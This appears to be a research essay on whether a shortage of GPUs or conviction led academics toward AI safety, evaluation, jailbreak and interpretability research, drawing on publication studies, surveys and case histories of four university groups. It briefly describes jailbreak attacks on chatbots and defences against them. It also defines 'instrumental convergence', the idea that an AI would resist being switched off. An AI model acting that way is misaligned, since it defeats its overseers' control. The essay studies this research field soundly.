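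Besiroglu and colleagues forecast that academics would scrutinise large models less, whereas the scarcity explanation implies that they would scrutinise them more. But the forecast rested partly on the expectation that companies would stop sharing their models, and companies instead sold access to many of their best models and released the weights of others. If the forecast was wrong, its failure would be only modest support for the scarcity explanation, because it tested an assumption about secrecy at least as much as one about compute.

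### What companies and universities studied before ChatGPT

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022) compared the subjects of company and university research up to August 2020. They sorted the abstracts of AI preprints (papers posted online before peer review) into more than 500 topics according to which words occur together. Their three measures of diversity were how evenly research is spread over the topics, how different the topics are from one another, and a combination of the two. On most versions of these measures, diversity rose after 2012 and levelled off towards the end of the decade.

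In random samples of 1,000 papers, company research was narrower than the rest on every measure. Across 188 individual organisations, the difference was weaker after adjusting for how much each one published, and it was reversed on one version of one measure. Companies concentrated on language, images, recommendation systems and the hardware for training large networks. Academics gave more attention to medicine, law and ethics, and to older methods that need less data and computing.

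This fits the prediction that a shortage would spread academics over many subjects that need little compute rather than send them all to safety. It also fits a simpler explanation, that academics have always studied a wider range of subjects. Klinger and colleagues raise the possibility that some of the diversity is a kind of failure, in which academics stay in older subjects out of inertia or because they lack the skills and infrastructure for newer ones. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they call their analysis descriptive rather than causal.

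Research on attacks fits the scarcity explanation poorly. Klinger and colleagues identified a topic on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, and on ways of defending against them. Companies gave a larger share of their research to this topic than academics did, the opposite of what the scarcity explanation implies. Much of this work was on image classifiers, and attacking those differs from getting a chatbot to give forbidden advice. Still, researchers with plenty of GPUs were choosing to attack models years before ChatGPT.

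Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Berkeley and Stanford had some of the narrowest research of any organisations in the data, alongside Google and Microsoft, though the estimates for single organisations are very uncertain. These four were also among the universities that collaborated most with companies. Comparing leading universities with leading companies may therefore miss much of what distinguishes a typical university group.

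### How many GPUs each kind of paper used

A direct test would compare the hardware behind safety papers with the hardware behind other papers. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) came closest in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*. They collected 6,517 papers on foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models) from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. They used a language model to extract the number and type of GPUs from each paper, and also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers.

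Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, the same number that Khandelwal and colleagues found a typical academic could use for days at a time. The mean was 46, because a few projects used thousands. Only papers about pre-training used significantly more GPUs than the others. Security papers, a category that covers attacks, privacy and robustness, had a lower median, but the difference was not statistically significant.

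Hao and colleagues found no significant difference between academics and companies, but Besiroglu and colleagues found that company-affiliated teams at NeurIPS in 2021 reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams did. Both results can be right, because a few huge projects can raise an average without changing the median. About 30% of the company teams at NeurIPS had better hardware than the best-equipped academics, while many of the rest used much the same machines as university groups.

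The null result for security papers is weak evidence that they need as much compute as other papers. Only 16.5% of the papers had a usable GPU count. Papers on language and images made up 92% of the collection, leaving about 515 on security, data mining, explainable AI and other subjects. If those papers reported their GPUs as often as the rest, about 85 had a usable count, and only some of those were on security. With so few papers, the team could probably have detected only a large difference.

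The GPU counts that papers do report are also unreliable. The survey covered 312 papers. Authors supplied a GPU count for 288 of them, human readers found one in the text of 172, and the language model found one in 116. Among 140 papers with both a published and a self-reported count, 46% of authors said they had used more GPUs than the paper stated, and 15% said they had used fewer. Some had left out failed experiments, and others had described only their largest set-up.

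Missing GPU counts are a particular problem here because the research that uses the least compute is the most likely to lack them. Someone who attacks a company's model through its public interface may use no GPUs and so have none to report. A comparison of reported GPUs would leave out such projects, which are the ones the scarcity explanation is about, and would overstate how much compute security research uses.

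The categories are also a problem. Hao and colleagues gave each paper a single field, so a paper on jailbreaking a language model might count as security or as language research. They had no category for safety, and evaluations could fall under benchmarks or empirical studies, along with a lot of work unrelated to safety.

Better reporting would not fully solve the problem, because Hao and colleagues measured the compute that a project used, not the compute that was available to its authors. A doctoral student at a university with a thousand GPUs may write a paper on jailbreaks that needs only one, and her paper would look like the work of someone short of compute. A significant difference in compute use between security papers and others would have confirmed that attacks need little compute, as individual studies already show, but not that people without GPUs choose to study attacks more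 often.

### Safety's share of university and company research

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found that safety took up a larger share of research at five leading companies than at six leading universities, the reverse of what the scarcity explanation predicts. The study covered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with 1,178 of them classed as research on safety and reliability. The academic papers came from Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington, and the company papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

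| Group | Safety papers | Other generative AI papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six universities | 795 | 6,104 | 11.5% |
| Five companies | 383 | 2,157 | 15.1% |
| Six universities, adjusted for authorship | 438 | 3,140 | 12.2% |
| Five companies, adjusted for authorship | 255 | 1,272 | 16.7% |

The larger counts, which Strauss and colleagues label as all generative AI papers, must exclude safety papers, because the four unadjusted counts add up to exactly 9,439. The shares in the table allow for this. The adjustment credits each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. Strauss and colleagues report the adjusted shares as 12% and 16%.

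A gap of about four percentage points is too large to be due to chance, but it may depend on what counts as safety. The definition covers eight categories, from alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend) to privacy, policy and the safety of AI agents. Alignment includes making a model functional and helpful, so a company's work to improve its product, such as training a chatbot to follow instructions better, can count as safety research. Performance benchmarks also count, under testing and evaluation. A narrower definition might exclude more company papers than university papers.

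The scarcity explanation also fits some categories better than others. Companies' influence, measured by citations, was greatest in alignment and in testing and evaluation. Academics supposedly took up evaluation because they lacked the compute for anything else, yet the companies with the most compute were publishing more and more of it. Academics were much more prominent in research on ethics and bias. That research often needs little compute, but it also has a long history at universities and may embarrass a company that sells the model.

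Universities and companies differ more sharply on some subjects. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words about risks in actual use. After adjusting for authorship, they found 53 academic papers on misinformation and related abuses and eight from companies. They found 28 academic papers and 24 company papers on hallucinations and other factual errors, a subject that took up about twice as large a share of company research as of academic research. Companies lose customers when their chatbots hallucinate, while the harm from misinformation falls mostly on other people. Commercial interest therefore seems to explain this pattern better than the cost of the experiments.

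### How far the sample decides the answer

Strauss and colleagues first kept only papers whose title or abstract contained a word such as "safety", "control", "testing" or "risk", which removed about half. They then used an OpenAI model to filter out papers that were not actually about safety, which removed most of the rest, and to assign each remaining paper to one category based on its title and abstract. It is unclear how often a careful human reader would agree with these classifications. Random errors would blur the difference between universities and companies, but the model would exaggerate the difference if it classified papers as safety research just because they mentioned safety, as companies often do.

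The choice of companies probably matters more. Anthropic and OpenAI both began with an unusual interest in the dangers of AI, and the database that supplied most of the papers contained no Anthropic papers. Strauss and colleagues therefore collected papers from the two companies' websites and added those gathered by Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) for *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a review specifically of safety research. Strauss and colleagues did not search Meta's website in the same way, and they count only 64 Meta papers after adjustment, which is very few for a company that publishes so much.

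Anthropic and OpenAI together account for 126 of the companies' 1,527 adjusted papers. If more than about 84 of those 126 were on safety, which seems quite possible given the broad definition, the other three companies gave safety a smaller share of their research than the universities did. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft as a group would then fit the scarcity explanation, while Anthropic and OpenAI would be studying safety despite enormous computing budgets, presumably from conviction, commercial interest or both.

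Secrecy could produce the same reversal. A company has commercial reasons to hide how it builds its models and fewer to hide research on how they fail. Strauss and colleagues found a steep fall in Google DeepMind's published research between 2023 and 2024 and cite reporting that it was deliberately holding papers back. If the five companies published all their safety research, they would need to withhold only about 30% of their other research for safety's true share to be the same as at the universities.

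Delaney and colleagues point to a bias in the other direction, since companies may also withhold work on attacks and defences that would help an attacker. It's hard to know which bias is larger. Safety probably takes up a similar share of research at leading universities and leading companies, perhaps somewhat more at the companies. If shortage of compute were the main reason for studying safety, its share should be much larger at the universities.

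The choice of universities weakens the test, however. These six are among the richest in the country, and four of them are the ones that Klinger and colleagues found to resemble companies. Groups at poorer universities might well have turned to safety in greater numbers, or they might instead be fine-tuning models for uses such as reading hospital notes.

Strauss and colleagues explain the pattern without mentioning a shortage of GPUs. They think that commercial incentives and a philosophy centred on existential risk shaped the companies' research, and that the philosophy later spread to universities through centres at Berkeley and Stanford. They give what amounts to the conviction explanation even though they criticise this philosophy. Their counts do not test this explanation either, because researchers seldom say in an abstract why they wrote the paper.

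### The companies' own safety papers

If academics chose safety subjects because they need little compute, companies should at least favour different ones. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Research on human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of the models' answers, made up 39%. This roughly fits the scarcity explanation, since the work improves products and benefits from access to a large model.

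Of the companies' safety papers, 24% were on interpretability, 13% on robustness to unusual inputs and 11% on evaluating dangerous capabilities. Nearly half therefore dealt with the same broad subjects that academics are supposed to have chosen because they lacked the compute for other work. Although companies also published on interpretability, Delaney and colleagues remark that it may suit academics particularly well because better techniques don't require the largest models.

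Companies published almost nothing on some other subjects. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on the safety of several AI systems interacting, and only one that deliberately created a small model with a dangerous tendency to study it. Academics with a few GPUs could do at least some of this work. Comparing how often academics and companies took it up would be a good test of how cost affects the choice among safety subjects, but Delaney and colleagues did not collect academic papers.

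### A broader set of universities

Movva, Balachandar and colleagues (2023) report findings more favourable to the scarcity explanation in *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*. They collected 16,979 preprints on language models from January 2018 to early September 2023 and identified authors' employers from their email addresses. The sample covered 280 academic institutions and 41 companies, so it included far more ordinary universities and far more companies that have never trained a frontier model.

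Academics writing without company colleagues were about three times as likely as company researchers to write on a topic that combined applications with benchmark evaluations. They also wrote more about bias and harms. Teams that included company authors seldom wrote about interpretability. Company researchers were two to three times as likely to work on efficiency and model design, and they favoured commercially useful tasks such as search and speech recognition.

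Of the 50 most cited papers of 2023, 23 introduced a new model, and 19 of those had a company author. Another 17 evaluated an existing model on new tasks, and 12 of those had an academic author. These numbers are small, and a paper can have both company and academic authors, but the counts support the common impression that companies build models and academics test them.

Movva and colleagues' results conflict less with those of Strauss and colleagues than they seem to, because many evaluations are not about safety. Academics may do much more evaluation than companies in general do and still devote no larger a share of their research to safety than the leading AI companies. One would expect this if scarce compute moved academics away from building models and something else determined how many of them took up safety research.

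The wider sample contains 2.3 academic papers for every company paper before 2023, and 3.3 in 2023. The largest gains went to universities in Asia, while Google's share of all papers roughly halved. The share from the ten most productive US universities slipped from 18.8% to 18.0%, a change too small to be significant. Much of the rise in the ratio therefore reflects growth at universities outside the US and companies publishing less, so it is poor evidence that American universities changed direction.

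Later counts cover more papers but are less informative about their subjects. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) covers AI preprints from 2021 to 2025, when the yearly number rose from 12,520 to 44,832. Among papers whose authors' employers could be identified, academics alone wrote about 62% in 2021 and 65% in 2025, while companies alone wrote about 9% in both years. Maganur and Kejriwal could not identify the employers for more than a third of the 2025 papers. The split between sectors stayed fairly stable through the arrival of ChatGPT, but they did not compare what the sectors studied.

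### Newcomers from other fields

The number of academics who attack language models could rise because researchers arrive from other fields, even if nobody stops training models. Movva and colleagues found that half of the first authors in the 2023 papers had never written about language processing before, and neither had 39% of the last authors, who are usually the heads of the groups. More than half of the new first authors had published in other fields, and they had written more about security, robotics and software engineering than experienced language researchers had.

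The newcomers often kept working on their old subjects. Movva and colleagues list privacy and adversarial risks among the topics the newcomers wrote about. A security researcher who spent ten years breaking into software and then tried breaking a chatbot was applying existing skills to a new target, and had never been building large language models in the first place. Cost may have made the move easier, but prior expertise and the sudden importance of chatbots explain it well enough.

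Experienced authors, by contrast, wrote more about interpretability and about evaluating models. Scarcity is more likely to have made them change subject, since some of them had presumably trained language models before. But Movva and colleagues found that research on BERT and the internal representations of text was shrinking as a share of the field, and suggest that researchers had moved to closed models whose internals they could not see. University groups were no better supplied with GPUs in 2023 than before, so a shortage alone would not have reduced this research, which needs relatively little compute, but the secrecy around closed models might have.

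Of 998 foundation-model papers in which Hao and colleagues could identify the type of funder, about 85% acknowledged a government, 29% a company and only 10% a philanthropic foundation. Philanthropists do not seem to have paid for much of the wider turn to foundation models, but they could still matter a great deal to safety research, because their money may be concentrated there.

### When academics work with companies

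Papers written jointly by academic and company researchers give a rough indication of what academics study when they can use a company's computers. Movva and colleagues found that these papers covered much the same topics as papers by company researchers alone. The correlation between the two sets of topic preferences was 0.66, where 1 means identical rankings, while the correlation between joint and purely academic papers was −0.87. Joint teams worked on efficiency, translation and models that combine images with text, and seldom wrote about bias, harms or interpretability.

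This pattern fits the scarcity explanation, which predicts that academics who gain access to a company's hardware will stop studying other people's models and help to build new ones. However, Movva and colleagues point out that many joint papers come from doctoral students on internships, whose projects may reflect the company's priorities more than their own. Companies also choose their partners, and a professor who already works on efficient training is a more obvious choice than one who documents the harms of the company's products.

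Data on collaboration would be more informative if it followed the same academics over time. If a student wrote about bias at her university, about efficiency during a summer at Google, and about bias again when she returned, the company's instructions would be the most likely reason for the change. If she returned and kept trying to train models until she ran out of GPUs, compute would look more important. Movva and colleagues compared topics across papers but did not follow individual researchers.

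### Levels, trends and the missing comparison

Most of these comparisons concern levels, whereas the claim is about a change. Suppose that safety took up 2% of a university's language model research in 2018 and 12% in 2024, while a company went from 15% to 16%. The company would still devote a larger share to safety, even though the university had shifted towards it much more. Strauss and colleagues' totals for 2020 to 2025 are equally compatible with this history and with one in which both groups moved towards safety together after ChatGPT, for reasons unrelated to who owned the GPUs.

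The evidence on timing is mixed. Papers on BERT multiplied before ChatGPT existed, while academics were steadily losing their place among the builders of large models. A growing compute shortage would produce this kind of gradual change, although BERT was also new and interesting. The later change was more sudden than the growth of the compute gap. Hao and colleagues studied eight conferences and found that foundation models were the subject of 2% of papers in 2022, 10% in 2023 and 35% in 2024. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the limitations of language models, also dates a shift in topics to the second quarter of 2023.

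Researchers who move between sectors complicate any comparison of trends. An academic who cares about safety and needs a frontier model to study it may join Anthropic. Her move then raises the share of company papers that are about safety and lowers that share at her old university. In that case, scarce compute would have reduced safety research at universities, and companies would look more committed to safety partly because universities could not keep researchers who cared about it.

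None of these studies follows the same groups as their compute changes. Researchers could do this by recording how many GPUs were available to several hundred groups each year, the subject of each paper, and whether its authors trained a model, tested one or examined its internals. The useful comparison would be between groups that gained or lost a lot of hardware and similar groups whose hardware stayed the same. Researchers would need to record whether a group trained a model separately from whether it studied safety, because a group could return to training models to study how dangerous behaviour develops.

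Published papers cannot supply the hardware records, since five out of six don't give even the number of GPUs used. Universities have some of this information in the logs of their shared clusters, though a group may also own machines or rent them elsewhere. Even with good records, the study would have to follow individuals as well as groups, because a university that buys a large cluster often hires people who want to use it. Its research could then shift towards building models even if none of its existing safety researchers changed subject.

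## What academics say about their choices, and what their groups did

Few researchers have said publicly what they would have worked on with more GPUs. More have written advice for worried colleagues or explained why they now think AI is dangerous. These statements are easier to judge when compared with what particular groups studied before and after the shortage began.

### Advice for academics who cannot scale

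Togelius and Yannakakis argue that a professor who found $50,000 for cloud computing still couldn't compete with companies like OpenAI. The money would buy more computing power than a stack of gaming PCs provides, but they estimate that it cost OpenAI a few hundred thousand dollars to teach an agent to craft a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft, an experiment that ran for nine days on 720 GPUs. Most experiments also fail the first time, so a group would need continuous access to computing on that scale.

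Togelius and Yannakakis describe a second obstacle besides compute. Most members of an academic group are doctoral students, who need several first-author papers to get a job. Building a large model takes many people months or years and yields one first author, and some of the team must do plain software engineering that earns no academic credit. One student can test or attack a released model and write it up with a couple of colleagues. So academic careers push people towards the same subjects as a lack of compute does, and would still do so if every professor had plenty of GPUs.

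They describe two kinds of researcher who analyse released models. One looks for the circuits a model has learned, which may help somebody with more resources build a better one. The other acts as a gadfly and keeps finding ways to break the model. They call this valuable to science and society whatever the companies think of it, but warn that "it might not be the kind of research you want to do". They present such work as one more thing a professor can do without a data centre, and don't call it safety research.

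Neither of them took this advice. Both have tenure and work on AI for games, which they chose long before the cost of GPT-4 became a concern, and they say they are writing mainly for doctoral students and postdocs. Their essay is good evidence that breaking other people's models looked like a sensible response to scarcity in 2023, but not that anyone had responded that way.

Saphra and colleagues advised patience, concluding that differences in scale tend to be temporary and that small labs need not abandon their whole research direction. They recall a 2005 keynote at which Franz Och of Google showed that his translation system kept improving as he gave it more text, up to more than a trillion words. Academics in the room feared for their grant applications, and doctoral students for their dissertations. Commercial systems then dominated the rankings for years. But in 2013 an academic group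 with modest hardware convincingly won the contest for translation into English, thanks largely to KenLM, an efficient free program.

The precedent is encouraging, but it was probably an easier case than today's. Computing power that doubles every two years would have grown 16-fold from 2005 to 2013. If the compute used to train frontier language models kept growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates it has since 2020, it would grow almost 400,000-fold in eight years. Saphra and colleagues acknowledge that the new requirements are rising much faster than Moore's law, and they put some of their hope in better algorithms and in groups that pool their resources.

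They also recommend work on evaluation, because a careful researcher with little hardware can still make progress there, whereas more computing and more data bring predictably smaller returns. They argue on scientific grounds that as models improve, the remaining mistakes become subtle and the old scores stop measuring anything useful. Better measures also help developers train better models, which is nearly the opposite of what someone worried about the pace of AI would want. Saphra, who studies interpretability, was then at Harvard's Kempner Institute, which has more GPUs than any other university owner counted above, so scarcity does little to explain her choice of subject.

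*Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023) asked a few well-known researchers, "Are academics screwed?" Kyunghyun Cho of New York University answered "No" without elaborating. Max Welling of the University of Amsterdam thought academics might be "playing a different game", and recommended working with physicists, chemists and biologists. Andrew Gordon Wilson, also of New York University, preferred problems that require mathematics more than scale, such as building the symmetries of a molecule into a network. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon said academics would keep their lead in subjects like causal inference, but that many "might need to refocus" or move to industry.

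Only Alex Smola, who worked at a start-up, named interpretability as a subject that academics can pursue more easily than companies. The editors also put the question to GPT-4, and its reply, which recommended ethics, interpretability and robustness, was closer to the common account than most of the professors' answers were. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute listed interpretability and better evaluation among the field's biggest neglected problems, but she was answering a different question, about what researchers should work on, and her scientific reasons would apply at any budget. If these answers are representative, academics in 2023 expected a shortage of compute to lead them into many different subjects.

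Eric Wong of the University of Pennsylvania calls his work safety research. In July 2025 he gave a talk at a machine learning workshop titled *Dynamic & Stateful Evals of Safety on the Frontier: What can Academics do?* He recommended tests that adapt to each model to find new weaknesses, and tests for misuse spread over many steps that each look harmless alone. His abstract warns of "a looming crisis for academic safety research", which he attributes to the material that tests require rather than to compute. As models become more capable and better defended, a useful test has to involve more dangerous material, and he fears that this could close the subject to most academics.

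The academics who complained most about scale recommended analysis and evaluation as good science, while the one who presented it as safety worried about a different barrier. None of them says they took up safety because they couldn't afford to train models, and the strong form of the claim depends on statements of that kind.

### Academics who gave risk as their reason

Some academics have said publicly that they chose their research out of conviction. Samuel Bowman, a language researcher at New York University, urged his colleagues in a 2022 essay to engage with concerns about safety, because much more capable models might arrive soon and could do catastrophic harm. He started an alignment research group at the university and later joined Anthropic. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has said that ChatGPT's arrival led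 him to shift his research towards safety. In 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to continue that work. Neither man lacked access to computing by academic standards.

In 2018 Bowman helped create GLUE, then one of the main benchmarks for language models, so he knew a great deal about evaluation before he cited risk as a reason for his work. His concern about risk may explain why he applied this expertise to safety, but not why he had it.

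Concern can also follow from the research. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The comments include one from Dawn Song, whose group at Berkeley has studied attacks on machine learning for about a decade. She writes that progress in AI capabilities is accelerating, and that "we see this directly in our evaluation work", which shows that AI agents can now find and exploit weaknesses in real software. On this account, evaluating models strengthened her concern. If a researcher is asked years later why she took up evaluation, she might sincerely cite a fear that she developed while doing it.

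Over a thousand people at these companies, which have more compute than anyone else, were worried enough to sign. People can evidently be concerned about safety without being short of compute, though signing takes less commitment than changing what one researches.

### How widespread the concern is

A few prominent researchers changing their views could not explain a shift across hundreds of groups, so it matters how many others share those views. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked people who had published at leading AI venues how much society should prioritise safety research, compared with how much it does now. They defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than improving what they can do.

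| Survey | People who answered the question | Share who wanted safety research prioritised more |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 167 | 49% |
| Summer 2022 | 263 | 68% |
| October 2023 | 1,329 | 70% |

The rise since 2016 is far too large to be chance. The rise between 2022 and 2023 is well within the margin of error, although ChatGPT came out between those two surveys. Most of the change in opinion therefore happened while the compute gap was growing and before chatbots became famous. This timing fits a slow spread of either conviction or scarcity. It does not fit the idea that ChatGPT frightened academics in general into a new subject, because papers on language models multiplied in 2023 while this opinion hardly changed.

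Researchers can also want society to do more of something without doing it themselves. In the same survey, 54% of respondents rated one of the main worries about advanced AI, that a system will do exactly what people ask for rather than what they want, as a very important problem or among the most important in the field. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. Anyone who expects conviction to change what whole groups work on has to explain why so many people who hold that conviction keep working on other things.

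*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, from mid-2024. Of the 4,260 responses used, 77% came from people in universities or research organisations, and about a quarter of those who gave a country worked in the United States. The team asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%. Another 4% named alignment and control, and only 3% named existential risk. About 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks or balanced them.

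These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones, because a person can want more safety research without fearing extinction. The 3% figure weakens one version of the conviction explanation, in which academics took up safety because they feared for human survival. They could still have taken it up out of concern about more ordinary harms. Someone who worries about criminals using chatbots has a good reason to study jailbreaks, and someone who worries about misinformation has a reason to run evaluations. Because respondents were asked for only one worry, the results also leave out their second and third.

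Each team has its own outlook. Grace and colleagues had money from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both fund work on existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues think public debate exaggerates such risk, and they criticise the other survey for asking researchers to put probabilities on catastrophe. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in the Grace survey because he thought the questions assumed an existential-risk perspective. If others declined for the same reason, the published level of concern is too high. Grace and colleagues looked for this kind of bias and found little. Only about a tenth of their respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of AI smarter than humans. But only 15% of the people they contacted responded, and the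 response rate for O'Donovan and colleagues was 7.6%.

Many researchers seem generally uneasy about catastrophic risks from AI without knowing the arguments for concern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 78% of the experts surveyed thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. People who study existential risk regard this idea as elementary.

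Researchers' opinions may have become stronger since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinions from autumn 2026 may well affect what researchers work on next, but can't have caused what they did in 2023.

### How far to believe any of this

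People are bad at explaining their own motives, even when they aren't trying to please a safety funder or persuade a dean to buy GPUs. The essays come from tenured professors, but doctoral students often choose the projects and seldom write essays about their choices. The people with the strongest motives of either kind may have left for companies, as Bowman did, so both academics' accounts and the compute surveys would miss them.

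*Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (Work, 2016), a master's dissertation at University College London, draws on 12 anonymous interviews with machine learning researchers in the United States, Canada and Britain in the summer of 2016. All of them described a trade-off between resources and control over what they studied. One said that some research needed data and computing "on a scale that you just can't build in academia". Others in industry played this down, since researchers still had to show that a new method worked on public datasets that anyone could use. None of the interviewees was desperate, and most wrongly expected the companies to lose interest in a few years and the researchers to return to academia.

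Work also describes a survey from around 1990, in which Rappa and Debackere asked some 700 neural network researchers why they had entered the field. Those who had joined before it became fashionable were more likely to say that it was intellectually compelling. Those who joined during the boom gave more weight to recent successes, other people's good opinion, available funding and a "lack of other topics". If academics behave the same way now, their motives depend partly on when they entered the field. Researchers who studied attacks or interpretability in 2017 may have done so out of curiosity, while those who arrived in 2023 may have been drawn by funding and the topic's popularity.

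### Four groups before and after ChatGPT

A group's actions are harder to embellish than its explanations. The four groups below are among the best known for attacking, evaluating or interpreting models. They were chosen because they do this work, so they can't show what happened to groups that faced the same compute shortage and worked on other subjects. They are more useful for checking whether the shortage came before they took up the work.

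| Group | From about 2017 to 2022 | Since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon (Zico Kolter, Matt Fredrikson) | Proofs that an image classifier resists small changes to its input; new designs for language and sequence models | Attacks on chatbots; making models smaller; safer training data |
| Pennsylvania (Hamed Hassani, George Pappas, Eric Wong) | Training image classifiers to withstand attacks and natural changes | Attacks on chatbots and defences for them; attacks on robots that language models control |
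| Berkeley (Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt, David Wagner) | Attacks on image classifiers; robustness benchmarks; a broad knowledge test for language models | Studies of why jailbreaks work; defences; tests of hacking ability |
| Northeastern (David Bau) | What parts of an image network detect, begun at MIT; where a language model stores facts | The internals of larger language models; the shared service NDIF |

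Every group was doing a version of its present work years before ChatGPT. In 2016 Nicholas Carlini, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Wagner published an attack that defeated a leading defence for image classifiers. In 2017 Wong, then a student at Carnegie Mellon, and his adviser Kolter published a method for proving that a classifier would resist a whole class of attacks. The same year, Bau and colleagues published a way to label what individual units in an image network respond to. GPT-3, which put the leading language models out of reach for most universities, came three years later.

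The subject did not entirely predate the compute gap, which had already begun to open. Universities' share of the large models was falling throughout the 2010s, and Work's interviewee was complaining about it in 2016. But this shortage did not stop groups from working on image classifiers. A group with a few gaming cards could train a respectable classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny pictures.

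Robustness was also an odd subject to choose to save compute. The usual defence at the time was adversarial training, in which researchers alter pictures to fool the classifier during training and train it to label them correctly. If each attack takes seven steps to construct, every update of the classifier needs about eight passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training.

The Carnegie Mellon group responded by reducing the computation its research needed. In 2020 Wong, Leslie Rice and Kolter found that a much simpler attack during training gave about the same protection if it began from a random starting point. They trained a robust CIFAR-10 classifier in six minutes, compared with ten hours for an earlier fast method, and one for the far larger ImageNet collection in 12 hours instead of 50. The limit on compute changed the group's methods but not its subject, as the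 weak form of the claim predicts.

When they turned to language models, they reused their earlier methods. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Kolter had shown how to protect an image classifier by running it on many noisy copies of a picture and taking a vote. In October 2023 Alexander Robey, Wong, Hassani and Pappas at Penn protected chatbots in much the same way, using randomly altered copies of the user's prompt. Wong had by then moved from Carnegie Mellon to Penn by way of MIT. I think this is the clearest evidence for prior expertise as an explanation, since even the method is recognisably the same.

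Carnegie Mellon also provides the best evidence among the four that scarcity changed a group's research. Kolter's group used to design language models. In 2019 Shaojie Bai, Kolter and Vladlen Koltun tested a new kind of network on a standard language-modelling benchmark, and it cut the memory needed for training by up to 88%. Nobody at a university could have trained such a design at the scale of GPT-4 to see whether it still worked. By 2023 the group's most famous paper was about attacking other people's chatbots. With a company's computers, some of its members would quite possibly have gone on designing language models. But the change may also have come about because Bai graduated and the next students had other interests, since different people in the group did the robustness research all along.

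"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models", published in July 2023, shows why the possible causes are hard to separate. Its first author, Andy Zou, had earlier worked at Berkeley with Dan Hendrycks, Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt. Zou and his co-authors developed their attacks on open-weight models and found that they often worked on commercial ones too. They acknowledged funding from the US military and the National Science Foundation, and thanked the Center for AI Safety for much of the computing. Hendrycks had co-founded the Center, a non-profit that lends GPUs to academics who do safety research. When a group is short of compute and a donor offers it some on condition that it studies safety, scarcity makes the offer attractive, but the donor's convictions determine the subject. "Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries", which Penn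 researchers published that October, described attacks that needed even less compute. At about the number of queries given in the title, a university group could run them very cheaply.

Fear of advanced AI gave Steinhardt's circle at Berkeley a reason to study robustness well before there were chatbots to attack. In 2016, three years before he set up his group there, Steinhardt co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which helped make the subject respectable among machine learning researchers. Hendrycks, a student of Steinhardt and Song, published a test of language models' general knowledge in 2020 and a long list of unsolved safety problems, with robustness first, in 2021. In 2023 his Center organised the one-sentence statement in which many leading scientists compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

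Yet people with different views did the same research. Hendrycks's best-known robustness benchmark, from 2019, measures how well image classifiers work on pictures degraded by blur, snow and other common problems. His co-author was Dietterich, who later refused to answer the survey about extinction, so the two evidently disagreed about why the work was worth doing. Song and Wagner came from computer security, where breaking systems is part of the job and needs no theory of superintelligence to justify it. CyberGym, a more recent test that Song's group built from 1,507 known vulnerabilities in 188 software projects, follows from that background.

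Bau moved to language models more gradually. He studied image networks at MIT, and in February 2022, shortly after moving to Northeastern, he and colleagues including Kevin Meng showed that they could find and edit individual facts inside GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a free model with 6 billion parameters. They presented this as a question about where a model stores facts. The work came after GPT-3 and nine months before ChatGPT. Bau kept working on interpretability, but switched from image models to language models when those became more interesting to study. It no doubt helped that the open models available then would fit on a machine that a university group could own.

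### What the groups did with more computing

Bau's group is the only one of the four that has clearly led a large purchase of shared hardware since ChatGPT's release, through NDIF, and it still does interpretability. This is only weak evidence that conviction, or at least settled interest, explains the group's choice rather than a lack of compute. The National Science Foundation funded NDIF to serve interpretability research, so Bau could hardly have used the money to train a competitor to Claude. A gift of GPUs with no conditions would be a much better test, but universities rarely receive one.

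The Carnegie Mellon group has gone back to training language models. In 2025 Pratyush Maini, Sachin Goyal, Kolter and colleagues pre-trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on text they had filtered and rewritten to make the model safer from the start. Lipton, who had said two years earlier that building the biggest models might not suit academia, was a co-author. Neither explanation fully accounts for this work. The researchers trained a model when they had the resources to, which fits the scarcity explanation, but their aim was to study safety, as the conviction explanation would predict.

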